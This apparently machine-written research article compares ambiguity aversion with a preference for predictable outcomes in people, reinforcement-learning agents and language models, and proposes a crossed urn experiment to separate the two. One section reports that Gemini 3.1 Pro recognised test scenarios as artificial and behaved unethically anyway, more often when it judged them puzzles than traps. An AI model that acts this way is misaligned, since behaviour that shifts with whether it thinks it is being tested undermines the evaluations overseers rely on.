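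Recent models are less sensitive to wording and order than older ones were, with Claude Opus 5 a clear exception. Mikaelson and colleagues rewrote the token gamble in 37 ways that kept its meaning and added 31 different irrelevant sentences, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer. When the most extreme fifth of the versions was left out, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved, while those of Claude Opus 5 varied by about 0.9 tokens. Swapping the order of the options moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46. (The paper calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, so Opus 5 is the least stable.) These shifts are larger than the 0.4-token difference between Opus 5 (9.10) and four other models (9.50)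 in the table above.

The stakes in all these experiments were hypothetical, and a model has no obvious use for money. In one of Tak and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote in its reasoning that an AI has no personal preferences and can't receive money, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered $30. Since a model's reasoning can contradict its answer even on a question this easy, its explanation for choosing an urn is weak evidence of why it did so.

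Mikaelson and colleagues tried to make the stakes matter by telling models that their tokens would determine, for example, how many processor cores they would get. Of the 42 comparisons that passed quality checks, 20 showed a reliable effect, and in 18 of those the models shifted towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to the stakes. It is unclear whether the other models treated the consequences as real or had learned that people become more careful when something is at stake.

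Post-training, the training that follows learning to predict text, may also have taught the models to be careful. It often rewards answers that people rate highly, and people may rate cautious advice highly. "Choose the urn you know about" sounds like cautious advice. Bini and colleagues suspect that post-training is part of the reason larger models' preferences look human. Claude Opus 5's behavior fits this explanation, since it valued the token gamble at 9.10 when playing for itself but only 7.98 when playing for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol made no such distinction, so post-training does not always have this effect. Neither urn experiment tested the explanation directly by comparing one model's urn choices before and after post-training.

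### Do language models try to reduce their own prediction error?

Some AI safety researchers argue that language models act to make their own predictions come true. If so, a model might favour predictable outcomes even though nobody rewarded it for doing so. The argument has four steps:

1. A language model is a predictor. Each word it produces is a claim about which world is most consistent with the text so far, and no separate goal or reward lies behind it.
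2. Tools and post-training turn these predictions into actions. When a model can run code or send messages, what it writes changes what it reads next, which closes a loop between its predictions and its surroundings.
3. To work well with people, the model must predict what they expect of it. It therefore develops a model of itself and learns to predict its own behaviour.
4. An action is then a belief that becomes more likely because the predictor holds it, such as "I will pick up the glass". A goal is something that the predictor expects to happen and that depends on its actions, such as "I will have had a drink".

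On this view, a model reduces its prediction error partly by changing the world to match its expectations. Supporters point to tests in which Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that a scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It was more likely to do so when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation than when it thought it was a trap. A system with fixed goals should be less sensitive to the kind of story it is in, whereas a predictor would continue whichever story seemed most coherent.

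This is a reasonable account of why models' behaviour depends so much on context. It also fits the urn results, because choosing the known urn is the most likely continuation of Ellsberg's problem. But it does not imply that a model will choose actions that make the world more predictable.

One gap is in the training. A model learning from text has a loss of −log₂ p for each word, where p is the probability it gave that word. Suppose the text reports tosses of a fair coin. A model that gives heads and tails 50% each has a loss of 1 bit per toss. One that gives heads 99% has an average loss of 3.3 bits, so training pushes it back towards 50%. When the trained model writes its own reports, about half the tosses come out heads. It has learned to reproduce the coin's unpredictability but has had no opportunity to reduce it, because its predictions can't change the training text.

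Post-training is different because the model's outputs can affect what it reads next. But it usually rewards helpful answers or completed tasks, not accurate predictions. A model could still learn to prefer predictable situations if it earned more reward in them, just as a forecaster that influences events can gain by making them more predictable. That preference would come from the reward rather than from learning to predict text.

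The argument's step from predicting one's own actions to predicting their results is also weak. Of the two $10 machines, one always prints a star and the other prints one of eight symbols at random. A model can correctly predict that it will use the random machine and still face 3 bits of uncertainty about the symbol. A model that is good at predicting its own actions could therefore prefer either machine.

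The urn experiments can't show whether language models prefer predictable outcomes or only known odds, because each trial ends when the model chooses an urn. The model never sees a ball drawn, so neither choice gives it a harder prediction to make than the other. A fair test has to let the model's choice determine what it reads next.

For example, a model could choose between two tools that are equally useful for its task but add different kinds of irrelevant text to their results. Experimenters can measure how predictable that text is to the model by averaging −log₂ p over the words. The claim would gain support if the model kept choosing the tool with the more predictable text, especially if it accepted a lower reward to do so.

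The model might still be imitating people, who may also prefer tidy and familiar text. The evidence would be more convincing if two models made opposite choices, each favouring the text with lower surprise under that model. The preference should also appear when the extra text is meaningless to people, such as strings of symbols that follow a rule the model has learned. If, as the argument holds, acting in the world turns a predictor into an agent with this preference, the preference should be stronger in models with more training in using tools, even when that training did not reward predictable results.

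## Experiments that could separate the two preferences

To separate ambiguity aversion from a preference for predictability, an experiment has to vary knowledge of the odds and outcome entropy one at a time, holding the other fixed. This section describes such an experiment for people and learned agents. We devised the design, including its gambles, predicted prices and sample sizes, and nobody has run it. Several of its safeguards come from published experiments.

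### Two bags and a crossed design

Every gamble starts at $30 and uses two draws. A ball from the *size bag* sets an amount of money, and a ball from the *direction bag* decides whether the player gains or loses that amount. The size bag is always open to inspection and comes in two versions:

- Option A has 18 balls marked $6 and two marked $26. It therefore pays $24 or $36 with probability 0.45 each, and $4 or $56 with probability 0.05 each.
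- Option B has ten balls marked $2 and ten marked $14. It therefore pays $16, $28, $32 or $44 with probability 0.25 each.

The two direction bags each hold 100 red and blue balls, one in a 50/50 mix and the other in an undisclosed mix. The player chooses which colour means a gain. Pairing each of the two size bags with each direction bag gives four gambles. The table assumes that every proportion of red in the undisclosed mix is equally likely.

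| Option | Odds | Outcome entropy | Residual noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Known | 1.47 bits | 1.47 bits | 0 |
| A | Unknown | 1.47 bits | 1.19 bits | 0.28 bits |
| B | Known | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| B | Unknown | 2 bits | 1.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

Options A and B both have a mean of $30, four possible prizes and no skew. Their variances and expected absolute errors also match:

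- A: 0.9 × 6² + 0.1 × 26² = 100, and 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 26 = 8
- B: 0.5 × 2² + 0.5 × 14² = 100, and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 14 = 8

Matching the absolute error also means that any belief about the direction bag changes the expected payoffs of both options equally. If the chance of a gain is p, each option has an expected payoff of 30 + 8 × (2p − 1). A maxmin chooser who thinks p could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and whose utility is proportional to money, values each option at $1.60 less than at even odds, so ambiguity aversion gives this person no reason to prefer A or B.

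All four gambles require two draws, both after the player chooses, so the gambles have the same number of stages and the same timing. Timing matters because people often prefer betting on a future draw to betting on a hidden past one.

The choice model gives each option the value

V = M − a × U − h × H − c × U × H

where M is the expected payoff in dollars, U is 1 if the odds are unknown and 0 if they are known, and H is outcome entropy minus 1.73 bits, the midpoint between A and B. The coefficient a is the price of unknown odds, h is the price of a bit of entropy when the odds are known, and c is the extra price of a bit when they are unknown. The probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is

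1 / (1 + e^(−s × (V₁ − V₂)))

where s measures how consistently the person follows these values.

Someone with h = $1 and no other preference values A at 53 cents more than B. If people treat the undisclosed mix as a 45% chance of a gain, roughly as they treated vague 50% forecasts in the test–retest reliability study, the predicted price of unknown odds, a, is 8 × 0.1 = $0.80.

Participants choose between each gamble and a series of sure amounts, and the amount at which they switch is their price for the gamble. The sure amounts are perfectly predictable, but they are the same for all four gambles, so comparisons between the gambles remain fair.

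### Tails and rare prizes

A and B still differ in more than entropy. A's prizes run from $4 to $56, which gives it fatter tails, and its probabilities are unequal.

Ordinary risk aversion usually makes fat tails unattractive. A person with square-root utility values A at $28.93 and B at $29.11, and a person with logarithmic utility would also prefer B. Risk aversion would therefore be a poor explanation for choosing A. Choosing B would be only weak evidence against an entropy penalty, because someone with square-root utility and a penalty below 34 cents per bit would still choose B.

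Rare prizes create a more serious problem, because some people may overlook them. Without its 5% prizes, A looks like a gamble between $24 and $36, which a person with square-root utility would value at 59 cents more than B. People and learned agents are especially likely to overlook the rare prizes if they learn the odds from experience, because ten draws from A have a 35% chance of including neither extreme prize. Other people exaggerate small chances. With the probability-weighting curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, and utility proportional to money, B is worth 45 cents more than A.

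Once its estimates have settled, the surprise-sensitive learner is indifferent between A and B if its penalty d is at most 0.25. With a larger penalty, its estimates fall far enough below $30 that the average forecast errors differ between the two options. At d = 0.5, it values A at $26.00 and B at $25.33.

Another pair of gambles, C and D, can separate these explanations from an entropy penalty. C has 18 balls marked $11 and two marked $1, so its rare prizes are in the middle of the range instead of at the ends. D has ten balls marked $7 and ten marked $13.

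| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common prizes | $24, $36 (45% each) | $16, $28, $32, $44 (25% each) | $19, $41 (45% each) | $17, $23, $37, $43 (25% each) |
| Rare prizes | $4, $56 (5% each) | None | $29, $31 (5% each) | None |
| Mean | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Variance | 100 | 100 | 109 | 109 |
| Expected absolute error | $8 | $8 | $10 | $10 |
| Outcome entropy | 1.47 bits | 2 bits | 1.47 bits | 2 bits |

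The next table shows which gamble each explanation favours when the odds are known, and by how much.

| Explanation | A or B | C or D |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty of $1 per bit | A by $0.53 | C by $0.53 |
| Square-root utility | B by $0.18 | C by $0.01 |
| Exaggerating small chances | B by $0.45 | C by $0.22 |
| Overlooking 5% prizes, with square-root utility | A by $0.59 | D by $0.09 |
| Surprise-sensitive learner, d = 0.5 | A by $0.67 | D by $0.21 |

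Of these explanations, only the entropy penalty predicts a preference for both A and C. However, a group's average could show the same pattern without an entropy penalty. If half the people overlook rare prizes and half exaggerate them, the group would slightly favour both A and C on average, by about 7 cents each. The analysis should therefore check whether the same individuals favour both.

Unequal probabilities are harder to remove, because four equally likely prizes always have 2 bits of entropy, so any four-prize gamble with less entropy must have unequal probabilities. An experimenter can instead compare two unequal gambles. Option E has 16 balls marked $5 and four marked $20. It has the same mean, variance and absolute error as A and B, but an entropy of 1.72 bits. Someone who merely dislikes having no favourite among the prizes would like A and E about equally, whereas someone who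 penalises entropy would place E roughly halfway between A and B.

Option E can also test whether people care about best-guess accuracy or entropy. The best guess is right 45% of the time for A, 40% for E and 25% for B. If people care about best-guess accuracy, the price difference between E and B should be three times that between A and E. If they care about entropy, the two differences should be nearly equal.

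### Unknown odds with the same forecast

Players who name the winning colour themselves have less reason to suspect that the experimenter has rigged the bag, but they may still think one colour more likely than the other. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, each bag held two chips, and people in one group chose a colour before choosing between a known and an unknown bag. Of the 42 who bet on the unknown bag, 32 had chosen blue. Those 32 may have thought blue more likely, liked the colour, or responded to its position on the page.

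Believing that one colour is more likely in the unknown bag could hide someone's ambiguity aversion completely. Someone who thinks their colour has a 55% chance expects an extra 80 cents from that bag, which cancels the predicted reduction in its value from unknown odds. The same belief hardly changes the outcome entropy, lowering it by less than 0.01 bits.

Experimenters can remove this bias by asking about both colours. Suppose a person finds a bet on red from the unknown bag as attractive as a known 52% chance, and a bet on blue as attractive as a known 38% chance. The person seems to think red is more likely, but the two matching probabilities add up to only 90%. *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity* measures aversion by this shortfall:

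aversion = 1 − matching probability for red − matching probability for black

The shortfall here is 0.10, whatever the person believes about the mix. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* proves that matching probabilities capture attitudes to ambiguity. It also confirms a separate tendency to treat all subjective likelihoods as fifty-fifty, which should matter little for the direction bag because the forecast there is already close to 50%.

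Bags are convenient for experiments because their colours are symmetrical, but a result should also hold for ordinary events. *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced indexes of ambiguity aversion and of this fifty-fifty tendency that control for people's beliefs even when the experimenter doesn't know them. *Belief hedges* generalises the idea to sets of events chosen so that uncertain beliefs about them cancel out.

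The crossed design instead needs an event that each person considers exactly as likely as not. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017) show how to find one in *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity*. They asked 82 students to choose between winning €50 if the temperature on a future afternoon was below a threshold and winning €50 if it was above, and varied the threshold to find where each student was indifferent. These thresholds averaged 2.6°C for Rotterdam and 0.2°C for New York.

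Their method works because both bets offer the same prizes and depend on the same source of uncertainty. They assume that a person values a bet on an event E by

f(P(E)) × u(prize) + (1 − f(P(E))) × u(nothing)

where P(E) is the person's probability for the event and f is an increasing function that includes any aversion to unknown odds. Indifference between the bets means that f gives the same result for both events, so their probabilities must be equal. The experimenter doesn't need to know f or u. In our design, a temperature above the person's own threshold could replace a ball of the winning colour. The forecast would still be 50%, though the method does assume that people have a probability for every event, and the smooth model doesn't fit its formula.

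Experimenters can also vary the amount of ambiguity. Suppose players see ten draws from the unknown bag, with each ball returned, and five are red. Someone who began with every proportion equally likely still puts the chance of red at 50%, so outcome entropy doesn't change, but the information gain from another draw falls from 0.28 to 0.06 bits. An ambiguity-averse person should therefore mind this bag less than before the draws, while an entropy minimiser should be indifferent to the change. Experimenters can prepare several bags and use one whose ten draws split evenly. This involves no deception because players see everything that determined the choice.

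In *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity*, 98 students became less averse to ambiguity when they had more information. The shortfall in their matching probabilities averaged 0.16 for an urn with no sample and 0.09 for urns with samples of various sizes. For 40 of them, the best-fitting line implied that they liked slightly ambiguous urns and disliked very ambiguous ones. But the experimenters had filled the urns by rolling a die and told the students so, which arguably makes the bets compound lotteries with known odds. Aoyama and Hanaki (2024), in *Experimental Evaluation of Random Incentive System under Ambiguity*, avoided this by letting students in another experiment determine the mix, and our design would do the same.

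### Stopping players from hedging

Asking about both colours allows the hedging described earlier. If the experimenter pays for one randomly chosen answer, the random selection works like Raiffa's coin toss, so an ambiguity-averse player can choose the unknown bag both times.

*Randomize at your own Risk* found evidence of this. Half of the people who made a single choice picked the known bag. Among those who answered for both colours, 25% to 29% picked it both times. Drawing the paid question in advance made no clear difference, although *Experimental Elicitation of Ambiguity Attitude Using the Random Incentive System*, by Baillon, Halevy and Li, had proved that this can restore truthful answers if people think of the random draw as happening first.

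Aoyama and Hanaki repeated the experiment in Japan with larger groups and found no such drop. Of the people who made a single choice, 35.5% chose the known bag, compared with 45.5% of those who answered for both colours with the paid question drawn first and 40.5% of those with it drawn last. They suggest their participants were more inclined to treat each question separately. When we pool the two experiments, 42% of people avoided the unknown bag with a single choice and 36% with two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hedging may therefore be less common than it seemed from the original result, but it is easy to prevent.

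Our design uses one unknown bag, and players name their colour once for the whole session. No two questions then bet on opposite colours, so players cannot use random payment to hedge. In another group, the experimenters assign each player's colour by coin toss after the bag has been sealed. Averaging over the players assigned red and those assigned blue cancels out beliefs about the bag's contents, as asking each player about both colours would.

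A player could still toss an imaginary coin when naming a colour. *Randomize at your own Risk* tested whether people did this in a follow-up that filled the unknown bag only after they had chosen. Under some theories, an imaginary toss would then be useless. Choices didn't noticeably change.

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) offered students a real coin. This was the experiment mentioned earlier, in which betting on the known urn won 49% of the time and tossing the coin to choose a colour from the unknown urn won 50%. Each student made one paid choice. Some first watched the video explaining the coin's advantage, and some also watched the one arguing against it. The table shows how many bet on the known urn.

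| Videos | No coin on offer | Coin on offer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% |
| The advantage of the coin | 27% | 29% |
| Both | 58% | 23% |

Students who had no real coin could only imagine tossing one. Among students who saw both videos, offering the coin cut bets on the known urn from 58% to 23%. Ambiguity aversion can explain this drop because the coin removes the ambiguity. A preference for predictability cannot explain it, since the known bet and the coin bet both have practically 1 bit of outcome entropy. However, Kuzmics and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and any additional option might have drawn some students away from the known urn. The rise from 45% to 58% without a coin could also be due to chance.

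In the crossed design, some players could state how much they would pay to have a coin choose their colour for the unknown bag. An ambiguity-averse player who understands the coin should pay up to a, the price of unknown odds, while one who cares only about outcome entropy should pay nothing. After both videos, 23% of the students who were offered the coin still bet on the known urn, which suggests that some people will not understand the coin or will dislike anything involving the unknown bag. Players should therefore answer a question about their chance of winning with the coin before they name a price.

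### Feedback and comparison

A player may choose the unknown bag to learn about its mix. To separate this curiosity from a taste for unknown odds, the experimenter shows one group only the balls from the gamble they chose, and shows another group a ball from each direction bag whatever they chose. In the second group, choosing the unknown bag brings no extra information, so the active-inference agent that treats the mix as a hidden state should become indifferent between the bags. The experimenter retires the bag after one draw and says so in advance, because a player who could bet again would have a practical reason to learn about it. Only the player should see the result, since people avoid unknown odds more when others can judge them.

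In a third group, players see no balls, and the experimenter adds the prize to their earnings from an unrelated task without giving a breakdown. This group is mainly for measuring h. If players dislike being surprised, the price of entropy should be higher when they see the result. If they dislike evaluating complicated gambles, the price should be no lower when the result is hidden, and the experiment on lotteries with many outcomes suggests that it could be higher.

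Testing the effect of comparison also requires separate groups. Some players price gambles with both known and unknown odds, and others price only one kind. Comparative ignorance predicts that a will be larger in the group that sees both kinds. Because all players price A and B, the experiment can also test whether seeing the other direction bag changes the price of entropy, a change that no theory of predictability predicts.

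### Learned agents

Researchers can present the same gambles to a reinforcement-learning agent as a list of numbers, with the mix of the direction bag either included or left blank. Training should reward only the money the agent wins, with no bonus or penalty for surprise. The main version should also have no extra training objective that scores forecasts. Many agents have such an objective to help them learn, so researchers could add one in a second version to see whether it changes the agent's choices.

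The training gambles need to vary in mean, spread and entropy, so that low entropy doesn't happen to go with high payoffs. They must exclude the test gambles. Bags whose mix is left blank must be fair on average, so that a learned belief about them can't be mistaken for ambiguity aversion.

If an agent learns each option's value by trying it, the experimenter should make it draw from every option equally often before the test and then inspect its value estimates. Otherwise, one unlucky draw of A's $4 prize could make the agent avoid A permanently.

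Each training run starts from a different random seed, and the statistics should treat each run as one subject, like a person in a human experiment. A thousand choices by one trained agent measure that agent's habits precisely but are only one observation of what the training produces. Some agents will arbitrarily break ties towards A and others towards B. If each direction were equally likely, all ten of ten runs would lean the same way only 0.2% of the time, so arbitrary tie-breaking would be an unlikely explanation for that result.

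The experiment also needs agents whose preferences are known in advance, to check that the test can detect those preferences. One agent loses $1 for each bit of surprise, which should produce h = $1 and a = 0. Another trains on unknown bags that produce a gain 45% of the time, which should produce a = $0.80 and h = 0. If the test doesn't recover these values, equal prices from an ordinary agent would be weak evidence that it has no preference.

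The main dangers in testing a language model are that it recognises Ellsberg's problem and that it breaks ties by a rule such as "choose the known option". To reduce the first danger, experimenters should present the gambles in several unfamiliar settings with the same structure. One setting could be a warehouse with 30 crates, where a delivery schedule and a weather report determine how many arrive or leave. Reworded versions should change the order of the options and replace labels like "known" and "risky". The analysis should count each setting as one observation, because repeated answers to one prompt mostly measure the model's consistency.

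To distinguish a preference from a tie, the experimenter can find the model's switching price by raising the starting amount of the unknown option from $30.00 in steps of 10 cents. A model that always chooses the known option at $30.00 but switches at $30.10 has at most a very slight preference for the known option. A model that switches only at $30.80 values unknown odds about as people would if they treated them as a 45% chance.

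Outcome entropy depends on the agent's forecast, so the experimenter should also measure the probabilities the model gives to the four prizes. If the model gives each of A's prizes 25%, A and B are equally unpredictable to it, and its choice between them can't reveal a preference about entropy. The result of each draw must appear in the text the model reads next, or the model will have nothing to predict. Running the whole test on one model before and after post-training would show whether any preference comes from learning to predict text or from the later training.

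### How many participants?

For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference at the usual 0.05 level, an experiment in which every person prices both options needs about

n = 7.84 × (standard deviation of the difference / size of the difference)²

Suppose the difference between a person's two prices, averaged over the known and unknown versions, has a standard deviation of $3 across people, a figure that a pilot study would have to check. Detecting the 80-cent price of unknown odds would then require about 110 people. Detecting a penalty of $1 per bit, which separates A and B by 53 cents, would require about 250, and detecting a penalty of 50 cents per bit would require about 1,000.

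The case for an entropy penalty depends on finding a preference for both A and C, so each comparison should have a 90% chance of detecting a preference if it exists. That raises the required sample size from 250 to about 340. If people price A and B equally, a sample that size would rule out penalties above roughly 60 cents per bit, ignoring risk aversion.

The interaction is much harder to estimate because it is a difference between two differences. If the noise in those two differences is independent, detecting an interaction of $1 per bit takes about 1,000 people, roughly four times as many as detecting a penalty of that size.

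Separate evaluation also requires large samples, because comparisons between groups include all the variation in how much people will pay for any gamble. If these amounts have a standard deviation of $5, detecting an 80-cent difference between people who see only known odds and people who see only unknown odds takes about 610 people in each group.

Some participants should make only one paid choice, to check whether asking many questions changes the answers. Aoyama and Hanaki calculated that they needed 109 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting the drop reported in *Randomize at your own Risk*. Detecting a drop half as large would require about 450 per group.

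### Interpreting the results

The table matches possible results to their most likely explanations. "Equal" means that any difference is too small to matter.

| Known or unknown odds | A or B | C or D | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Equal | Equal | Ambiguity aversion |
| Known, but only when people see both kinds | Equal | Equal | Comparative ignorance |
| Known, until the unknown option pays 10 cents more | Equal | Equal | Tie-breaking |
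| Unknown, but only if choosing it reveals a ball | Equal | Equal | Curiosity, as in active inference with the mix as a hidden state |
| Equal | A | C | Predictability preference |
| Equal | A | D | Overlooking rare prizes, or surprise-sensitive learning with a large d |
| Equal | B | C or equal | Risk aversion, or exaggerating small chances |
| Equal | B | D | A taste for variety, as in active inference with outcomes as directly observed states |
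| Known | A | C | Both preferences, or a general dislike of unanswered questions |

If people prefer known odds as well as A and C, the experiment will have shown that neither preference can be reduced to the other, but the two could still have a common cause. The interaction, c, offers some evidence about this. If the two preferences were independent, their effects would add up and c would be zero. A positive c would mean that unpredictability bothers people more when they don't know the odds, which would fit a single source of unease that grows as the uncertainties accumulate.

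The coin provides another test because it removes the ambiguity without changing outcome entropy. If people with the coin value known and unknown odds equally but still pay more for A and C, the two preferences depend on different features of the gamble, even if both began as a dislike of not knowing.
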